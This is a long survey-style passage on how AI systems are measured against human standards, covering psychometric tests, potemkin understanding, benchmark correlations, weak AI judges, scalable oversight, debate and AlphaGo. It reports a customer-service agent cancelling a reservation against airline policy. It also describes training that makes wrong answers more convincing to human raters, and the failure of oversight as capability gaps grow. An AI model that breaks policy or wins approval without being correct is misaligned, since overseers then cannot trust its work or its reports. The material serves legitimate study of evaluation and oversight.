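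In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner described another unfair comparison, in which people often measure animals against an idealised human whom few real people resemble. He called this "anthropofabulation", because it combines a human standard with a flattering story about how well humans meet it, and he has since found it in arguments about AI. People often use the direction of someone's head and eyes to judge what that person can see. If a sceptic says, for instance, that a chimpanzee doesn't really understand what another chimpanzee can see because it only responds to these cues, the same reasoning should apply to people when they rely on them.

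Unlike anthropodenial, anthropofabulation can occur without any prejudice about animals. A judge may be willing to credit a chimpanzee with any ability humans have, but overestimate those abilities. In the first round of Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game, for instance, none of the students chose 0, so a psychologist who required an animal to reason all the way to 0 would be setting a standard that no student met in that round.

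Buckner's remedy is to give people and animals the same test under the same conditions, and to mark both by the same rule. This won't always be possible, since a person can be told in a sentence what a chimpanzee may need months of training to learn. The remedy also doesn't settle which tasks to choose. Scientific American quotes de Waal as saying that it seems unfair to ask whether a squirrel can count to ten if counting isn't what a squirrel's life is about. A squirrel might do better on a test of remembering where it buried its nuts, a task that people would probably need to practice.

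## Tests of AI systems against human standards

Buckner's remedy for unfair comparisons is to give people and animals the same test. Animals can't read test questions, but large language models can. These AI systems learn to predict the next piece of a text from huge amounts of human writing, and researchers routinely give them school exams, medical exams and IQ tests. But a test made for people relies on how people succeed and fail, which may differ from how a model does.

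Psychologists often measure a trait with opposing statements, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties", because someone who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports an experiment in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Among people, average scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among models, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. A model's high score for sociability may therefore reflect only a tendency to agree with statements.

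A score means the same thing in two groups only if the questions measure the same thing in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must check for it before they interpret a machine's score as they would a person's. The strict version is hard to meet, and *GYROval* notes that one index of human values fails it even between countries. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks. Some models' behaviour ran in the opposite direction to their scores, which seems a much worse failure than not meeting strict invariance.

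Exams have right answers, so a model can't pass one just by agreeing with everything. Exam scores can still lead a judge to underestimate or overestimate a model.

### Failing for the wrong reason

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that when a language model fails a test, researchers seldom consider causes other than a lack of the ability being tested, probably because they are anxious to avoid anthropomorphism. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight. A good teacher avoids a similar mistake when a nervous student fails an exam, by not concluding that the student knows nothing.

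Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's main example is grammar. They compared two ways of testing whether a language model can match verbs to subjects. In the first, a researcher shows the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asks which is the better English sentence. The second works without asking the model anything. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so a researcher can calculate the probability of each whole sentence. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Models often did better on the second test.

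To answer the explicit question, a model has to be sensitive to grammar, make a judgement about sentences, and report it as a 1 or a 2. Many small children who correctly say "the dogs are barking" would have trouble with that question too.

People may also get help that models don't. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

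It isn't always clear which part of a task is auxiliary. In one kind of analogy puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must work out that MNO becomes MNQ because the last letter moves forward two places. Models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that their performance fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the shuffled version requires counting places in an unfamiliar list, which models do unreliably unless they can run a program. This reply holds only if models can solve the shuffled puzzles when they have help with the counting.

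Someone who blames a failure on an auxiliary factor should be able to remove that factor and show that the score goes up. This seems the right way to treat all such explanations, because otherwise they can excuse any failure. For example, indifference to paint could excuse the elephants that ignored the marks on their heads.

### Time to think

A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, when the model has to answer at once, this is too little for many problems that have to be solved in steps. If the model writes out intermediate steps first, it gets more computation and can refer back to what it has written.

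Developers now train models to reason at length, and users can often set how much reasoning a model does. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) gave 300 logic puzzles to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. At the highest reasoning setting, it solved 81 times as many as it did with no reasoning. A judge who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model. Even the higher score probably understated the model's ability, because 35 per cent of the requests at that setting failed before the model returned any answer.

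Millière and Rathkopf ran a small demonstration with an experimental model that reasons by repeatedly revising its internal state, without writing anything down. One test sentence described someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of revision the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

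How much time it is fair to give a system depends on what the judge wants to know. To learn what the system can do, she should give it plenty of time. To learn how it will perform in a service that must reply within two seconds, she should give it two seconds and count any failure, whatever its cause.

The cause of a failure can also lie inside the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add as people do on a clock face, where five hours after ten is three. The network memorised the sums it was trained on and also developed a general method for any sum. For a while it did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered with the method. Its scores improved once training had removed those answers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the network had the competence even while it performed poorly, because the general method existed and researchers could isolate it.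 This is their reply to the objection that an ability so easily disrupted isn't worth much.

### Succeeding by another method

A judge can also underestimate a model that passes. Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it gets its answers in a different way from people. A model that has learned a method of addition that works for any two numbers can add, even if children learn a different method at school. Millière and Rathkopf think some linguists make this mistake when they deny that models have any real grasp of syntax because the models learn by predicting words. Researchers have found signs that models represent how phrases nest inside one another, though perhaps not in the way that linguistic theory proposes. Mechanistic chauvinism differs from Buckner's anthropofabulation, which sets the standard too high by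 exaggerating how well people do. A chauvinist may have an accurate view of people and still insist that models use the human method.

A judge may still reasonably object to some methods. Clever Hans's method didn't count as arithmetic because it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, not because it differed from a person's.

### Potemkin understanding

The opposite danger is that a model passes an exam without the understanding that a pass would show in a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few good questions can rule out all of them. For example, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

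The argument can be put more exactly. Let an interpretation f of a concept label every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set with this property:

for every interpretation f that people have, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

The condition covers only interpretations that people have. A program might apply the haiku rule perfectly except to poems that mention snow. No person misunderstands haiku that way, so no examiner would test for it, and the program would pass. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They conclude that a human exam is a valid test of a model's understanding if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do.

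To find out whether models have potemkin understanding, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all came out in 2024 or at the very beginning of 2025. They gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they often failed to use the concept:

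| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

The published rate for the first task, 55 per cent, is twice the share of wrong answers. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share so that guessing would score 100 per cent.

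They also asked models to write an example of a concept, or something that was not an example, and later to judge what they had written. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted what it had written about 32 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, the figure was less than 2 per cent. But o3-mini was much less consistent on another test, in which it made up questions about a concept, wrote a right or slightly wrong answer to each as instructed, and then marked the answers. In about a third of cases the mark didn't match the instruction, so either the answer or the mark was wrong.

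These are high error rates for models that could define the concepts, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They print examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. Some tasks also required more than understanding the concept. In one, the model had to construct a game that had an equilibrium and no repeated numbers in its table of payoffs. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player gains by changing alone, and a model could understand that but still fail the task by repeating a number.

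A simpler reply would be that a definition alone is too easy a test. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried requiring several correct classifications as well, but this helped only a little. Their standard for success was strict, though, because a model had to get ten further questions right. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right in only about 35 per cent of cases (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

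*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When a small model in the Qwen family got a question wrong, it chose the wrong answer most common among students 52 per cent of the time, and the largest did so 59 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. So models share many human mistakes, which is unsurprising if they learned from human writing. But a keystone, a set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand a concept, fails as a test of a model if the model has even one misunderstanding that people never have and the questions don't reveal.

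Later results suggest that the gap between explaining a concept and using it has narrowed in the best models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life, and scored how well they grasped each situation and how well they reasoned about what it allowed. All 15 did worse at the reasoning, by 24 per cent on average, but the gap was 28 to 37 per cent for the four weakest models and only 5 per cent for the strongest, GPT-6.1-sol. This gap differs slightly from the one between explaining a concept and using it, and people might well find the reasoning harder too.

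Some of the gap may also come from auxiliary factors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write out a correct procedure and then fail to follow it, and reports that the problem goes away if the model can hand the procedure to a program that runs it. That would help with long calculations, but not with deciding whether an angry Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy, the kind of question Mancoridis and colleagues asked about bias.

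### Strange intelligence

If models fail in ways that people don't, it may be a mistake to ask how near they are to the human level. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and very badly with others. To give it a single score, someone has to decide how to divide these into types and how much each type matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no way of doing this is uniquely correct, and another equally reasonable way could give a very different score. A list of tasks drawn up by people will favour people, because it will tend to leave out things they can't do, such as sensing electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

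Human intelligence has been called "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning only that AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. One recent test comparing the two is *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of 85 visual puzzles that involve, for instance, counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96 per cent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles. Claude Fable 5 solved three, although it was among the strongest models at reasoning and coding.

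Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that an absurd mistake doesn't, on its own, show that a system lacks great general ability. People fall for optical illusions, for example, and aren't considered less intelligent for it. Image-recognition programs can mistake a photograph for something else entirely after researchers change it too slightly for a person to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics' claim that such mistakes prove the programs understand nothing.

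A brilliant answer doesn't prove wide ability. Models already score above the human average on IQ tests. People who do well on these tests are likely to do well at many other things, but an evaluator can't assume the same of machines.

A system that miscounts the objects in a picture may be excellent at mathematics, but it is still bad at counting objects in pictures and should not be used to count pills.

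### Scores that rise together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. Among AI models, the correlations are strong. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (standard sets of problems for testing models) and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field.

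The weights given to different subjects affect which of two models ranks higher only when each model scores higher in at least one subject. If one model scores 90 in mathematics and 85 in coding, and another scores 60 and 55, the first ranks higher however much each subject counts.

Statisticians can also find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that this sum accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. For people taking mental tests, the usual figure is 40 to 60 per cent. Part of the 90 per cent reflects progress over time, since newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer allowed for release dates, the figure fell to 77 per cent. It was lower still, 64 per cent, among models from the period when developers began to specialise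 in reasoning, but only four of those models had complete results, too few to show a trend.

The choice of tests also affects how much of the variation among models a single factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, and suggests that many of these benchmarks measure much the same thing. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks modelled on psychologists' tests of memory and attention, and found that one factor explained only 39 per cent of the variation.

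The main claim about strange intelligence would hold even if models' scores on different tests were perfectly correlated. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a mathematics test where people average 50, and 2, 4 and 6 on a visual test where people average 96. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single number is enough to rank the models. But all three are better than people at one task and far worse at the other, so no single number could place them above or below the human level. The benchmark evidence supports a rough common scale for comparing current models with one another, but it doesn't support putting people on that scale.

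AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise together, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons. One deep ability may improve everything a model does, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. If there is one deep ability, a brilliant proof is a reason to expect good work on tasks the developer never thought of, but if the abilities are separate, it is only a reason to expect more good proofs.

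Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI found one small clue in a second, weaker pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did unusually well at carrying out tasks on a computer and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefit apparently didn't spread to everything else. A better test would use a skill that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what models were trained on. Failure on the visual puzzles is weak evidence even if no developer trained for them, because people tend to notice the tests that good models fail.

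### What would count as evidence of understanding

Millière and Rathkopf think the most useful evidence comes from testing people and models under matched conditions, with the same instructions, examples and chance to work things out, and then changing one condition at a time. Researchers therefore need to report those conditions. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues say an evaluation should specify, among other things, the system's settings, its tools and how much computation it may use. A perfect match is often impossible, because nobody knows how many worked examples for a model equal ten minutes of training for a person. Researchers can more easily test whether extra help changes the result.

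On Mancoridis and colleagues' view, matched conditions aren't enough, because a model could match people on every question and still misunderstand in a way no person does. They would want a keystone made for models, but researchers would have to know how models misunderstand things to make one. Until they do, the best substitute is to have a model use the same concept in many different ways, including some that no teacher would bother to test.

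Chilson and Schwitzgebel would accept varied tasks too, but only as evidence about tasks of those kinds. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly proposes asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. This is enough for someone deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, but it is less helpful if nobody has tested the model on that job, because they then need some reason to expect its success on other tasks to carry over.

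Studying a model's internal workings could supply that reason. If researchers could find the rule a model uses for haiku, they could check it for an exception about snow without guessing which poem would expose it. They could also tell a model that lacks an ability from one in which something else is suppressing it, as they did with the network that added on a clock face. But they can be fooled here as well, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. A researcher who finds what looks like grammar has to alter that part of the network and see whether the model's grammar changes.

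## Experiments with weaker judges and stronger AI systems

Developers often can't afford to have experts read thousands of answers from an AI system, so they use another AI system to score the answers. The newest systems are often better than the ones available to judge them. Researchers can also choose the judge and the system being judged separately, which psychologists can seldom do with people, and see what happens when the judge is weaker.

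### Judges that can't answer the questions

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 questions with correct answers. In one, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. Its expense for the nine months to December is $7,875, because the $21,000 total is spread evenly over the two years. A judge that counted only the cash paid by December would get $3,000 and mark the right answer wrong.

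Six models answered these questions and 40 others on mathematics and reasoning, and experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the six at answering the financial questions:

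| Help given to the judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o judged much worse on questions it couldn't answer, and worse still when it was shown its own wrong answer. This fits well with Dunning's explanation that people misjudge better answers because they compare them with their own. Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer restored most of the agreement, so it could evidently follow the material, and the questions being harder to judge can't be the main reason it did worse on them.

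A small model given experts' answers could judge better than GPT-4o without them. But the answers have to be right. In one comparison, average agreement across the judges fell from 0.46 without a reference answer to 0.21 with one that contained a mistake. Correct answers written by GPT-4o and checked by people worked almost as well as the experts' own, so a person has to check the reference answer but doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues examined the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for part of MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

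Judges who don't have the correct answer may go by other signs of quality. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that AI judges of mathematical problems tend to favour answers from stronger models even when those answers are wrong. Simple features of the answers, such as parts of speech, predicted 70 to 75 per cent of the verdicts.

Overall accuracy can hide a judge's leniency towards incorrect outputs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that AI judges recognised more than 96 per cent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 per cent of incorrect ones. Suppose 90 out of 100 outputs are correct. A judge that passes 96 per cent of correct outputs and catches 25 per cent of incorrect ones would assess about 89 of the 100 correctly on average, while a judge that passed everything would assess 90 correctly.

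### How many expert labels a judge can save

A judge that grades systems against its own answers can even rank better systems below worse ones. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. System A gets the same 70 right and 10 of the other 30, and system B gets the same 70 right and 20 of the other 30. On those 30, a system matches the judge only when it is also wrong, which happens 20 times for A and 10 times for B. The judge therefore gives A 90 points and B 80, although B is better, and would give a perfect system 70.

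Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge always reverses the ranking in this way when the questions have two possible answers and every system gets right every question the judge gets right. In practice, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79 per cent of questions correctly on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, scrambled the order of the ten best models as a judge but did not fully reverse it.

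Even a judge that agrees with experts 85 per cent of the time can rank systems wrongly. In the worst case, it could score one system 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without knowing more about its errors, a developer could trust its ranking only when two systems were more than 30 points apart.

The usual remedy is to have experts check a small random sample of the answers and use their verdicts, or labels, to correct the judge's:

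estimated score = judge's average score on all answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the checked answers

If the judge passes 60 per cent of all answers, and the true score on the checked answers is 20 points higher than the judge's, the estimate is 80 per cent. This estimate is right on average, but it can be off by chance if the sample is small. Dorner and colleagues asked how many fewer labels a developer needs when using a judge.

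The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. However many verdicts the judge gives, one label used with them is worth at most this many labels without them:

1/(1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed ½ if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it is judging. By the formula, such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

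An example shows where the limit comes from:

1. A system gets 80 of every 100 answers right. The judge passes 60 of the right answers, and fails the other 20 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. The judge is therefore right 80 per cent of the time, as often as the system.
2. Without the judge, the uncertainty about a randomly chosen answer, measured by its variance, is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
3. With the judge, there is no uncertainty about an answer it passes. An answer it fails is equally likely to be right or wrong, which gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The judge fails 40 per cent of answers, so the average variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.
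4. Dividing 0.16 by 0.10 gives 1.6, so 100 labels with the judge are worth 160 without it.

If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, at least half of the answers it fails will be right, so the experts will still have a lot to settle. The saving can come close to the limit of 2 when the system is very good. If the system got 95 answers right, and the judge failed the five wrong ones and five of the right ones, the same calculation would give 1.9.

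In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible saving with pass-or-fail verdicts was less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. The limit held even when the judge was somewhat better than the system it judged.

A developer can get by with fewer labels if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could cut the number needed to as little as a quarter. Choosing which answers to check also helps. In the example, someone who knew that the judge never passes a wrong answer could check only the answers it failed, and would need a quarter as many labels as without the judge. But she would first have to find out that the judge was that reliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of passing right and wrong answers in its estimate, and allows these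 rates to differ between kinds of output.

The theorem addresses how many labels a developer needs and assumes that someone can supply them. Dorner and colleagues note that the result applies equally to human judges, such as crowdworkers whose labels experts check. If a system is better than every available expert, there may be nobody to provide the labels.

### Judges that share the examinee's mistakes

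AI judges tend to mark their own answers too generously, so developers often use a different model as the judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough to prevent biased marking. They had nine AI judges, working without an answer key, mark other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The models being judged also took a multiple-choice version, which measured their actual accuracy.

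One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Goel and colleagues found the same bias between models from different families, provided they made similar mistakes. To measure similarity, they compared how often two models agree, a, with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy, c:

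(a − c)/(1 − c)

For example, suppose two models each get half of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 25 per cent of the questions, and they would choose the same wrong answer on about 8 per cent, so c, the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.33. If they actually agree on 60 per cent, their similarity is about 0.4. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

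The average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since good models and good judges are right about many of the same things. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes, because a judge that shares a mistake has no reason to object to it. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If this continues, adding more of the best models to a panel may protect less than it seems to. AICET found that majority voting among judges helped only slightly.

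Differences between models can also be useful in training. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model gained more on tasks where the two were less similar, presumably because the weaker model had learned things relevant to those tasks that the strong model had not.

### When a stronger judge makes different mistakes

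An improved judge may make fewer mistakes, or it may make different kinds of mistakes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI customer-service agents that can change the records of an airline or a shop. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and handled 2,160 simulated conversations from the benchmark tau2-bench. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that could not be cancelled under the airline's policy. The agent cancelled it anyway, the exchange ended politely, and the AI judge passed the conversation.

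When GPT-4.1-mini, the main judge, judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98 per cent of the time. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final records with the correct ones, on only 56 per cent of conversations.

Two people, one of them Im, then labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11, the agent had changed something it should have left alone, and in 55 it had done everything correctly. Im gave these conversations to several judges, with and without the company's policy:

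| Judge | Improper changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |

The weaker judge was far too lenient, and giving it the policy made almost no difference. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was about as likely to be too lenient as too harsh. With the policy, it caught every improper change but rejected most of the good work. The direction of the errors depended on both the judge's ability and the information it had. A developer who had learned to distrust the weaker judge's approvals would need to distrust the stronger judge's rejections instead when it had the policy.

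GPT-5.6 Sol was also more capable than the agents it judged. Even without the policy, about 26 per cent of its verdicts on whether the agent had handled the request correctly were wrong. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the two people often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy. They agreed in 65 per cent of conversations at first, and in 74 per cent after discussing their criteria.

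A much simpler check did as well as any of the AI judges. It flagged a conversation if the agent changed the records when the task didn't call for a change, or didn't change them when it did. It caught all 11 improper changes and wrongly flagged only two of the 55 correct conversations. Someone has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change, and the check misses changes that are called for but made incorrectly. Within those limits, it works however capable the agent is, because it doesn't depend on understanding the conversation.

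### Approval without correctness

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people approve of, so people's verdicts matter in training as well as in testing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training raised people's approval of a model's answers more than the answers' correctness. The models they used are now old, but the problem can arise wherever people can't reliably recognise a wrong answer.

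Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve of 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Overall, they approve of 65 per cent of its answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve of 70 per cent of them, overall approval rises to 80 per cent even though the model is still right only half the time. A developer who measured only approval would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

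### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it when an equally capable opponent pointed it out. This can work only if true arguments are generally more persuasive than false ones and the two systems are really trying to defeat each other.

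Whether debate seems to help depends partly on what it is compared with. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, review several experiments that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In many of these, the researchers assigned the adviser's answer, which was wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so the judges' accuracy fell as the advisers improved. But a judge who always trusted an adviser assigned its answer this way would be right only half the time, which makes it easy for debate to do better.

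An adviser that chooses its own answer is harder for debate to outperform, because the adviser is usually right. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this setup with weak AI judges in 2024 and found that debate had no consistent overall advantage. It made the judges more accurate when the system they were overseeing was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

The value of that trade-off depends on how often the system is right. Suppose debate raises a judge's accuracy by 20 points when the system is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the system is right. Overall, the judge gains about 1 point if the system is right 75 per cent of the time, but loses nearly 4 if it is right 95 per cent of the time. Even then, debate might be worth using if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

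Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern with people, except that debate did no clear harm when the system was right. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants guessed, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

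The participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had first read a one-round debate in which the model argued both sides. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. This half did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

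In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, the participant had noticed contradictions in the model's output, pieced together the answer from that output, or both. People would find fewer contradictions in a more capable system whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

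The participants in this experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Half also got questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its claims. The group with these extra questions was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent, so neither did better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

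Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues connect this with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. When a system is usually right, people can reasonably expect it to be right again, but they may then look for evidence that it is, which can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

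In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran simulated contests between AI overseers and the systems they oversaw, and found that oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. The participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it doesn't require them to tell when the model is wrong.

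## Evidence from chess and Go

In the experiments on AI judges, researchers needed an answer key to tell when a judge was wrong. In chess and Go, they can largely rely on the results of games instead. Ratings measure strength from results alone, and programs have clearly outplayed the best people at chess since about 2005 and at Go since 2016. Researchers can therefore study how people judge programs that beat them and how well those programs predict people.

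### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other.

Experts had little to judge AlphaGo by except five earlier games against Fan Hui, the European champion, all of which it had won. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience, and expected Lee Sedol to win. Hajin Lee, secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two had an equal chance. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* suggests that experts were not alarmed partly because AlphaGo had played so much like a person, using familiar openings and making some mistakes. But the win over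 Fan Hui set only a lower bound on its ability. Schaeffer may also have been right about the version he had seen, since DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo before it played Lee Sedol.

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a largely open part of the board. Players had long preferred the third or fourth line at that stage, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take too much territory beneath it. One commentator called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Google Arts & Culture describes a commentator double-checking his screens for an error. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. AlphaGo's network for predicting human play had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would choose that move.

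Fan Hui also found move 37 odd at first, but then called it beautiful. AlphaGo won that game, the second of the match, and its developers described the move as critical to the win. AlphaGo went on to win the match by four games to one.

A commenter in *what was so great about move 37*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that this praise proves little. People had never defined creativity or intuition, the commenter says, so after Lee lost they could stretch the words to fit whatever AlphaGo had done. The argument has some merit, because a win is weak evidence about any one move in a long game. If AlphaGo had lost, people might well remember move 37 as the blunder it first seemed. Fan Hui may be an exception, since he seems to have changed his mind by studying the move. But he had already lost to AlphaGo five times, which gave him good reason to look for a purpose in a move that seemed pointless.

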